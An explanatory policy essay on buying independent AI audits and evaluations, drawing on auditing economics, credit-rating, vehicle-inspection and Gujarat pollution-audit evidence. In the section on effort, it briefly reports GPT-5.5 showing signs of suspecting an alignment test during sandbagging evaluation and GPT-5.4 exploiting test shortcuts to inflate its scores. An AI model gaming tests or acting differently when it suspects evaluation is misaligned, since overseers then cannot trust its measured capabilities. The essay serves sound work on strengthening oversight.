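# How to buy independent AI audits and evaluations without a race to the bottom

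## What is being bought, who buys it and how quality can fall

In independent AI evaluation and auditing, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI company's models or checks the safety practices of that company (the developer). The evaluator is typically a nonprofit, sometimes a government institute or a commercial firm. The buyer, who awards the evaluator its contract, may be a government or the developer itself. Until 2026 developers mostly took part by choice. In July of that year Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A market is therefore forming for a service whose quality is unusually hard to judge.

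### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two simulated computer networks to test how far AI models can get through a cyberattack on their own. The attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, and the one on an industrial control system takes 7. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two attacks, at several computing budgets.

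An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it may include evaluations. Few have been done so far. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such audits, one of the earliest was METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards.

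An audit can be no more useful than its criteria. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

The buyer of an evaluation gets a report and sometimes the test itself, which they can run again on the next model. An audit provides an opinion, which under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, is a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

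### Who is buying

A government can buy evaluations for its own supervision. The European Commission's AI Office has picked a consortium under the research nonprofit FAR.AI to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The work is one part of a tender that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put at €9,080,000. A buyer like this has no stake in a clean result, or at least ought to have none. (Governments also test models with their own staff, and then nobody has to choose a supplier.)

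A developer can also buy an audit because the law requires one. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. California's governor signed laws in September 2026 that set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a registry of evaluators, as Johnson reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations of the same kind, and Connecticut has created a pilot in which certificates from such organisations would help a company in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes all such schemes because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, an arrangement usually called auditee-pays.

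Testing can also be voluntary, with a developer or a philanthropist paying for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out one developer's terms. OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the findings, but OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The evaluator METR runs on donations. It reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers meter the use of their models). METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, so a single evaluator can work under more than one of these arrangements.

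Brundage and colleagues describe a field where contracts are ad hoc and confidential, and where outsiders, even regulators, seldom know what the evaluator could examine or had the right to publish.

### The price race

A common way to buy something cheaply is a reverse auction, in which the buyer describes what it wants and suppliers underbid each other until the lowest bid wins. This works for printer paper because the buyer can specify the weight and count the sheets.

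An example with invented figures shows how this applies to evaluations. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs €400,000 to carry out and a quick one costs €100,000. The buyer would pay €600,000 for thorough work but only €120,000 for quick work, and can't tell the two kinds of evaluator apart because both submit the same confident prose. The quick evaluators win every time because they can bid below €400,000 and still make money. Competition among them then pushes the price down towards €100,000.

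Dropping the auction doesn't help much. A buyer who thinks half the evaluators are quick will value a contract with a random one at (600,000 + 120,000) / 2 = €360,000, which is less than a thorough evaluator's costs. Thorough evaluators therefore stay away, and quick ones make up more than half of those left. Economists call this adverse selection, which means that a selection rule attracts or picks worse suppliers because the buyer cannot tell them from better ones.

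Even a thorough evaluator can keep an extra €300,000 by doing the quick job once it holds a fixed-price contract. The temptation to cut effort after winning a contract, when the buyer can't observe that effort, is called moral hazard.

A contract can specify some of the evaluator's effort, such as the number of test tasks, the qualifications of the staff and the computing budget. But the buyer mainly wants the evaluator to look for danger as hard and as cleverly as somebody who badly wanted to find it, and no judge could establish afterwards whether it had. The European think tank interface notes that testing general-purpose models gives assessors great discretion over the exact method. Even a contract that requires 200 tasks can't enforce good judgement in choosing them.

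Quality can fall even when the buyer has good intentions. Buyers cannot see the quality of an audit or evaluation, so they pick the cheapest bid, and bidders compete on price at the expense of quality.

### The leniency race

Quality can fall when a developer that would rather not hear bad news chooses its own evaluator. The developer may be an excellent judge of evaluators, since its staff know the models and can see which outside teams test most thoroughly. But it picks the one most likely to pass it, and other evaluators notice who is getting the work and lower their standards. Prices needn't fall in this kind of leniency race, and a reliably lenient evaluator could charge a premium.

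Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and they say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Some developers want a rigorous evaluator because flaws are expensive when customers find them first. OpenAI, for example, asked outsiders to review its worst-case testing of gpt-oss before it published the model's weights, and changed the procedure on their advice. Other developers, probably many, don't much care how rigorous the evaluator is and just want the certificate. They will choose the cheapest evaluator that can issue one, which pushes evaluators to compete on both price and leniency.

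The distinction matters because a remedy for one race can do nothing about the other. For example, requiring every bid to meet a minimum quality score before the buyer compares prices protects a government that wants good work. But a developer that wants a pass will score the bids itself and make sure its preferred evaluator qualifies. Publishing evaluators' track records would help an honest buyer find the thorough ones, but a reluctant developer would use the same records to avoid them.

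Removing the pressure for leniency isn't enough to protect quality. If a regulator appoints the evaluator, the party that wants leniency no longer makes the choice. But if the regulator then takes the lowest bid, evaluators will compete on price again. Banning payment by result is sensible, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't tell good work from bad.

Audits are meant to correct adverse selection among AI developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits, careful developers pay for safety while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims. If customers can't tell a rigorous audit from a lax one, audits only shift this problem from developers to auditors.

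### Why "no danger found" gives so little away

An evaluator that searches for a dangerous capability and finds none reports the same conclusion whether it searched for six weeks or an afternoon, so the buyer can't tell from the conclusion how thorough the search was. The quality of many other services is also hard to judge at first, but a bad roof eventually leaks.

A buyer can learn little about an evaluator's thoroughness from a report of "no danger found". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten has the dangerous capability. A thorough search detects it nine times in ten, a quick search only twice in ten, and neither ever raises a false alarm. Thorough evaluators will then report "no danger found" on 91% of models and quick ones on 98%. A buyer who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the evaluator was thorough should lower that to 48% after one clean report,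 and only to 32% after ten in a row on unrelated models. But the difference in safety is large, because a cleared model has about a 1% chance of being dangerous after a thorough search and about an 8% chance after a quick one.

Real evaluations depend on effort in this way. In AISI's cyberattack tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported a much less capable attacker. AISI explains that evaluators cap budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, and that until recently the caps rarely changed the results. Since November 2025, that no longer seems true for the best models in cyber settings.

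OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sensibly concludes that a score which is still rising with budget is only a lower bound. It asks evaluators to disclose the budget, the software and tools around the model, and the checks they made on the result. This would help buyers compare token counts, but not how well evaluators used the tokens, and some of the most useful work doesn't change the score. In the playbook's example, the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. Reassuringly, the model answered correctly even when it had reason to hide its abilities. Apollo then reviewed the model's reasoning traces and found moderate or stronger signs, in 52% of the samples, that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator that skipped this review would have reported the same score and been more confident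 in it.

Careless evaluation sometimes makes a model look more capable than it is, rather than safer. METR's first pass on GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those, according to OpenAI, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. Skipping that review would have left the higher estimate in place. When evaluators are searching for a danger, however, careless work mostly misses things. Competition on price and competition on leniency will therefore both tend to produce clean reports, and outsiders can't tell from the reports which kind of competition is happening.

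### An old worry with new customers

People in AI safety raised the leniency problem when there was hardly a market for evaluations. *Would more model evals teams be good?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong when METR was still called ARC Evals, describes two scenarios. In the first, a government makes developers get a certificate from an approved evaluator before they train or deploy certain models, and lenient evaluators might then win market share. In the second, which is less obvious, developers sincerely want their bugs found, but the evaluators competing to find them all get good at catching easy bugs and miss the rare catastrophic ones. This is closer to a price race, because the buyer is honest but judges evaluators by the wrong measure.

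One respondent had earlier estimated about a 10% chance of a related failure, in which a group with much less demanding standards outcompetes a stricter one. They had the impression that most people were confident this wouldn't happen, perhaps because developers cared about extinction risk, evaluators got on well with them, and few groups were in the field. Another respondent welcomed competition between evaluators and thought that a single evaluator wouldn't remain the only one for long anyway.

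The reasons for confidence look weaker now. There are more groups, including the eight that founded the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for shared standards, in December 2025. The bigger change is in who has to buy. When testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes scrutiny can skip it, so the buyers are mostly developers that expect to benefit. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI engaged with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did. A legal mandate requires the reluctant developers to buy too. A developer that wanted no audit will prefer a lenient one to a strict one, and under auditee-pays it is free to look for one.

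A later forum essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, criticised evaluators' plans for relying on two kinds of regulation that did not exist: rules that demand independent audits, and rules that force a developer to act on worrying results. Illinois has since passed a rule of the first kind. But its audit is an annual check on compliance, and no release has to wait for it. A bad report would therefore harm a developer less than the refused certificate in the LessWrong scenario, and developers should have less incentive to choose lenient evaluators. Nobody has been able to measure that incentive yet, because the audit duty begins only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

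## Why evaluators go easy on the firms that hire them

An evaluator can go easy on a developer without being bribed, just because it wants next year's contract. The economist Linda DeAngelo explained the source of this pressure, and what helps an auditor resist it, in two papers on financial auditing. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounts and report it. By this definition, an evaluator that discovers nine dangers in ten but reports only half of those it discovers has a quality of 0.45. Leniency mostly makes reporting less likely, whereas the price race mostly makes discovery less likely. But an evaluator that would rather not report a danger can also avoid looking hard for it.

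### Low-balling

The other paper, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981), starts from the observation that an auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the staff have to learn how the client works. Suppose the first audit of a developer costs the auditor €300,000 and the second €200,000 (both figures are invented), and the developer needs only two. In the second year, a newcomer would have to charge €300,000 to cover its costs, so the incumbent can charge slightly less and make almost €100,000.

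Every bidder expects this profit, so they compete for it by bidding below cost in the first year, a practice called low-balling. The winning bid falls to about €200,000, which is €100,000 less than the work costs.

The auditor breaks even over the two years, but by the start of the second it has already sunk €100,000 into the client, which it will recover only if the client keeps it on. Economists call the second-year profit a client-specific quasi-rent. When the client threatens to leave, both sides know that the auditor would lose money.

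A client's leverage over its auditor comes from the profit the auditor still expects to earn from that client. DeAngelo thought it was a mistake to blame the low first fee, because the auditor has already given that discount and can't recover it by changing its report. A ban on below-cost bids would leave the future profit unchanged, and the winning auditor would keep it.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, found the argument rather mechanical. They pointed out that it depends on a learning curve, and that nobody had shown auditing has a significant one. A learning curve seems plausible for AI evaluation. Before its first test, an evaluator must negotiate access, satisfy the developer's security staff and build software around the model, and much of that work will be useful again the next year. But a new generation of models may make some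 of the learning worthless.

### What an honest evaluator needs

An auditor caught shielding one client will lose some of its other clients, because an audit from a discredited auditor is worth little to them. DeAngelo treated the profit expected from those other clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught. A large firm with many clients has more to lose than a small one, so it should be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the key private incentive for good work.

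A simplified version of the trade-off fits on one line. The evaluator reports honestly if

d × k × (profit from other clients) ≥ a × (profit from this client)

where a is the chance of losing this client for reporting a problem, d is the chance that a concealed problem comes to light, and k is the share of the other business that the evaluator then loses. The left side is the expected cost of concealment and the right side the expected cost of honesty. (Conscience, fines and lawsuits are all missing, and each would help.)

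If a = 0.5, d = 0.1, k = 0.5 and all clients are equally profitable, each other client adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the left side. The right side is 0.5, so the evaluator needs ten other clients to stay honest. If the client in question is worth twice as much as an average one, the evaluator needs twenty.

An evaluator of frontier models, the most capable ones, can't easily find ten other clients of that kind. Suppose there are six frontier developers and one evaluator serves them all. Its five other clients bring the left side to only 0.25, so it will conceal the problem unless a falls to 0.25 or d rises to 0.2. If three evaluators each serve two developers, each has only one other client, and a would have to fall to 0.05. Adding evaluators may be good for other reasons, but it makes each one more dependent on the clients it has.

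One way around this is to use a large testing or accounting firm, which has thousands of clients outside AI to lose. But those clients may not care about a botched AI audit. If a kettle maker sees no reason to drop its safety tester over one, k is close to zero for most of the firm's business. Another way is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in Gujarat, which lowers a. Inspecting evaluators' work raises d.

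The formula also assumes that an honest evaluator can lose only the client it reports on, which is probably too optimistic, because other developers will notice who wrote a damaging report. If honesty loses the evaluator a share s of its other business, then with N equally profitable other clients the condition becomes d × k × N ≥ a + s × N. With the same numbers as before and s = 0.04, the evaluator needs fifty other clients rather than ten. At s = 0.05 no number is enough, because each extra client adds as much to the expected loss from honesty as to the expected loss from concealment. DeAngelo's bond therefore works only if the evaluator expects to lose more of its other business by being lenient than by being candid.

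### When the bond rater changed its customers

Credit rating offers an unusually direct test of whether it matters who pays the evaluator. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the issuer won't repay. Until the early 1970s, they sold their grades to investors. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's for their ratings while investors still paid S&P.

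*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. Because the study compares S&P with Moody's, a general change in the bond market can't explain the result.

S&P's ratings rose modestly, by about 20% of a rating category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. The result is persuasive because S&P became more generous only towards bonds that were expected to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a better grade.

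Some of the rise in ratings may instead have reflected good news that the agencies had previously missed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timelier predictors of default than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher issuer profits later. The proposed explanation is that issuers tell more to agencies they have contracts with.

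Both effects could have been at work, and both could carry over to AI. A developer will show a contracted evaluator things it would never show a stranger, but the contract also gives the evaluator business to lose. A buyer who removes that commercial tie therefore needs another way to secure access, or the evaluator may be more independent but see less.

### What a rival does to standards

Jiang and colleagues show the effect of a paying client. The evidence from bond ratings on whether competition makes that effect worse is disputed. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could examine how S&P and Moody's changed their ratings where competition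 from Fitch increased most.

Credit ratings became more generous as Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in its share (one standard deviation) came with the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. Ratings also became less informative about default risk. In one comparison, firms with a low ("speculative") grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a high ("investment") grade when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

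Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it brings in good profits later. A new rival reduces those future profits, which are the bond in DeAngelo's terms, so the agencies have less reason to be careful today.

Fitch's growth wasn't random, and it may have been fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn's result held up under several checks, including one that predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 position alone. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence from government bonds is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share,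 but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. The bond studies alone are weak evidence that more competition generally makes raters more lenient.

Vehicle emissions tests give cleaner evidence, because almost every driver wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't undercut each other, but they could compete by being lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year, and would take the car's repairs elsewhere too.

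Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by a little under 0.1 percentage points. That is a small number, but 93% of cars passed anyway, so it amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. Several details point to cheating rather than, say, better-kept cars in busy districts:

- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, didn't respond to nearby rivals.
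- The effect was strong for cars built before 2001, whose tests a mechanic can rig more easily, and close to zero for newer ones.
- New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

The result for new garages gives reason to doubt that start-ups will keep established evaluators honest. A newcomer with no customers has almost nothing to lose if it is caught cheating, and 40% of New York's new garages closed within a year. When the price is fixed, a struggling newcomer has few ways to attract customers other than offering an easy pass.

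New York's effect may be small only because the market was already crowded. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government uses public tenders to set how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. About half the markets had a single firm. When a rival entered, the established firms' pass rate for older vehicles rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions test rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms turned away half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution near the affected stations rose by about 20%.

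The jump was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues also applied the New York method to Santiago, the capital, where many firms compete, and found practically no effect, as expected if the damage had already happened. Pass rates began to climb two quarters before a rival opened, presumably because firms wanted to be known for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

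The market for frontier AI evaluations is much more like the car inspection market in a small Chilean town than the one in New York. A monopolist can fail a car without losing the customer, so its *a* is close to zero. That changes as soon as a second firm enters. A developer with only one qualified evaluator available is in the same position as a driver before the second firm enters, but only if the law requires an evaluation. If testing is voluntary, the developer can punish even a monopolist by not testing.

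The garages also show the limits of DeAngelo's bond. An average facility in the New York data tested about 600 cars a year, so no single customer mattered much to it, and by her argument it should have been almost incorruptible. But its other customers wouldn't leave if they learned it was lenient, since many of them would welcome it. Only the state could punish it, and in 2010 New York revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Having many clients works as a bond only when those clients need outsiders to believe the certificate, and a driver needs only the sticker. A developer that wants to reassure a bank or a hospital does need to be believed, but one that only needs a signed report for the regulator is like the driver. A legal duty to have an audit will bring in more developers of the second kind.

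### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can get a lenient result even if every evaluator applies its standards in good faith, by hiring several and publishing only the most favorable report. Suppose each evaluator misses a certain danger 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires three, the chance of getting at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five, it is 67%.

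Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model of credit rating works the same way. The agencies report what they believe, but they measure risk imperfectly, and the issuer chooses which ratings to publish. The more complicated the asset, the more the agencies disagree and the more the issuer gains by shopping around. By that reasoning, AI evaluation should be prone to the same problem, because the results depend heavily on effort, software and judgement. But real evaluators share methods and blind spots, so their mistakes overlap and a developer gains less from each extra opinion than in the example.

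Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2012, let the agencies shade their ratings too. Their model works like this:

1. An agency posts a fee and studies the investment.
2. It proposes a rating, which may be better than its own analysis supports.
3. The issuer pays only if it likes the rating enough to publish it. Otherwise it can try the other agency.
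4. Some investors see through inflated ratings and others take them at face value.
5. If a highly rated investment fails, the agency's reputation suffers.

A rating agency inflates its ratings when the fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. This is more common when many investors are trusting and failures are rare, as in a boom, and when the issuer is a large or regular customer. In a broad range of cases, two agencies serve the market worse than one because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating, even though investors could in principle learn more from two opinions.

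Bolton and colleagues' remedy has three parts. First, the issuer pays upfront, so the agency has no reason to inflate its rating. Second, the rules force disclosure of every rating the agency produces, because the issuer could otherwise hide a bad one. Third, somebody oversees the agency's methods, because an agency that has already been paid may not bother to do careful work. OpenAI's rule that no assessor's payment depends on the findings partly achieves the first part. But its right to approve what assessors publish falls short of a duty to disclose every assessment that a developer commissions.

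Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain Becker and Milbourn's result. S&P and Moody's rate almost all publicly issued taxable corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating from either. The agencies can do this without being hired because listed companies' accounts are public. An AI evaluator can test a released model uninvited, but it can't audit a developer's internal practices that way.

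### The reply from reputation

Auditors and rating agencies have long answered that their business depends on their reputation. Becker and Milbourn quote a former Moody's executive who in 1995 called the agency's track record "our bread and butter". Covitz and Harrison found evidence for this view in a 2003 study of Moody's and S&P, concluding that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest, at least between 1997 and 2002. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, which covers the auditors of US stockbrokers, gives the risk of lawsuits as a second reason for auditors to do good work.

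Research on financial auditors doesn't settle whether they go easier on clients who bring them more business. DeFond and Zhang's 2014 review covers findings on both sides. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of managed earnings at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that fees for such services made no difference to whether auditors warned that a company might fail. Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that the big international audit firms were, if anything, stricter with the clients that mattered most to their local offices.

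That last finding is evidence against the view that dependence always leads to leniency. Auditors seem to recognize that a large client's collapse would make headlines and damage their reputation. But that concern failed badly as a safeguard in at least one famous case. Arthur Andersen had more than 2,000 listed clients to lose besides Enron, and it lost practically all of them after the scandal. One explanation is that individual partners sign off on audits, and a partner whose career depends on one client may risk the firm's reputation to keep it.

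For reputation to keep evaluators careful, their bad work must also come to light fairly quickly. Becker and Milbourn compare rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work other researchers have found improves with competition. Analysts make short-term predictions that soon turn out right or wrong, and the investors who use their work pay for it. Many bonds, by contrast, get their first rating ten or twenty years before they fall due.

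For AI, the speed of feedback depends on what the evaluator examined. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something and the developer then releases the model, other people may prove the report wrong within days. This makes d fairly high for public models and common capabilities. d is much lower for claims about how a developer guards its model weights, or about a model that only its own staff use. Claims about rare catastrophes are the worst case, because an evaluator could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

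So the reply is strongest for a firm with a broad client base and a valuable name, whose mistakes soon become public. Most of the evidence from financial auditing comes from such firms, which also face the threat of inspection and lawsuits. It is less reassuring about a young AI evaluator with three clients and confidential reports.

### Dependence without a fee

Developers give evaluators access to models as well as money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, so the fee on the right side of the formula is zero, but it studies models that belong to those companies. For a nonprofit research group, early access to the next model may be worth more than a fee, since it attracts donors and good researchers. If we replace profit in the formula with the value of access, the trade-off looks much the same. It may even be harsher, because a developer that tests voluntarily can withdraw access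 without breaking a contract or giving a reason.

Developers also have leverage over evaluators because they control the work. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator with a week to test a model before a fixed release date will report less than one with two months, even if everything it reports is true. Publication terms also affect the chance that a concealed problem is caught, since outsiders can't check a report they never see.

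People also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits, worked there too. Former staff can make audits better because they know where to look. But an evaluator's employees may also be examining former colleagues or a future employer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, along with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Because the field is so small, a cooling-off period would bar some of the few people who can do the work.

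FrontierMath shows how an evaluator can lose credibility through contract terms alone. The research nonprofit Epoch AI announced this benchmark of several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper the same day.

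After complaints on LessWrong in January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement or that Epoch skewed its work in OpenAI's favour. But outsiders, who had just learned that Epoch hadn't disclosed the funding, had to trust that OpenAI had kept its word and that Epoch had been impartial.

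Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It would have the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch withheld to check whether a model did suspiciously better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI's higher figure came from an earlier version of the model, with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Epoch's test gave readers a second score from someone other than the developer, and Epoch didn't need special permission to run it because o3 was already on public sale.

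## Choosing who appoints and pays the evaluator

The buyer's first decision is who will choose the evaluator and who will pay for the work. These can be different parties, as in South Korea, where the regulator picks financial auditors for companies that then pay the bill. Who chooses probably matters more than who pays, because an evaluator gains little by pleasing a developer that can neither pick nor drop it.

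| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays with disclosure | Developer | Developer | The developer still shops for leniency, only more openly |
| Approved list | Developer, from a regulator's list | Developer | The most lenient name on the list gets the work |
| Assignment | Regulator or a lottery | Developer | The evaluator may lack the right skills, and fees climb if nobody sets them |
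| Levy-funded pool | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | Managers buy cheaply, or developers lobby to shrink the fund |
| Insurer-paid | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | The insurer ignores losses beyond the policy |
| Government testing | Regulator | Taxpayers or a levy | Skilled staff are scarce, and politicians may want a particular answer |

Real schemes can combine these options. For example, a regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy. The best evidence on any option comes from factories in India.

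### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

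This system had many of the safeguards that a cautious legislator might write into an AI law. The board certified the auditors and recertified their teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements. Auditors were competing on leniency, because the plants wanted a pass, and also on price, because an auditor who had agreed the result in advance could save the cost of measuring.

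The board let four economists try something else, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have such an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

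- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying on average.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks.
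- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%.

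Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year (9 in 2009 and 15 in 2010). The same firm reported more pollution at plants that the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. This matters for designing an AI scheme because a licensing body that vets evaluators for integrity would miss the problem, whether it approved or rejected such firms.

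About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. The reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the estimate, which roughly halves when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

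Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest audits changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

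### A package nobody has taken apart

Every plant under the new rules got an assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately.

There is weak evidence that pay for accuracy and back-checks each made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they began to suspect that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused the changes.

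Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks, assigned auditors and adequate fees depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing better work, or split it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks do little to deter lenient auditing because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor will skimp just as one hired by the plant does. The reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

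Gujarat adopted only some of the package. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random, with no say for the regulator or the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. By the economists' own argument, an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a payment from the plant. An AI regulator with a tight budget might easily leave out back-checks too, because repeating an auditor's work costs much more than assigning the auditor.

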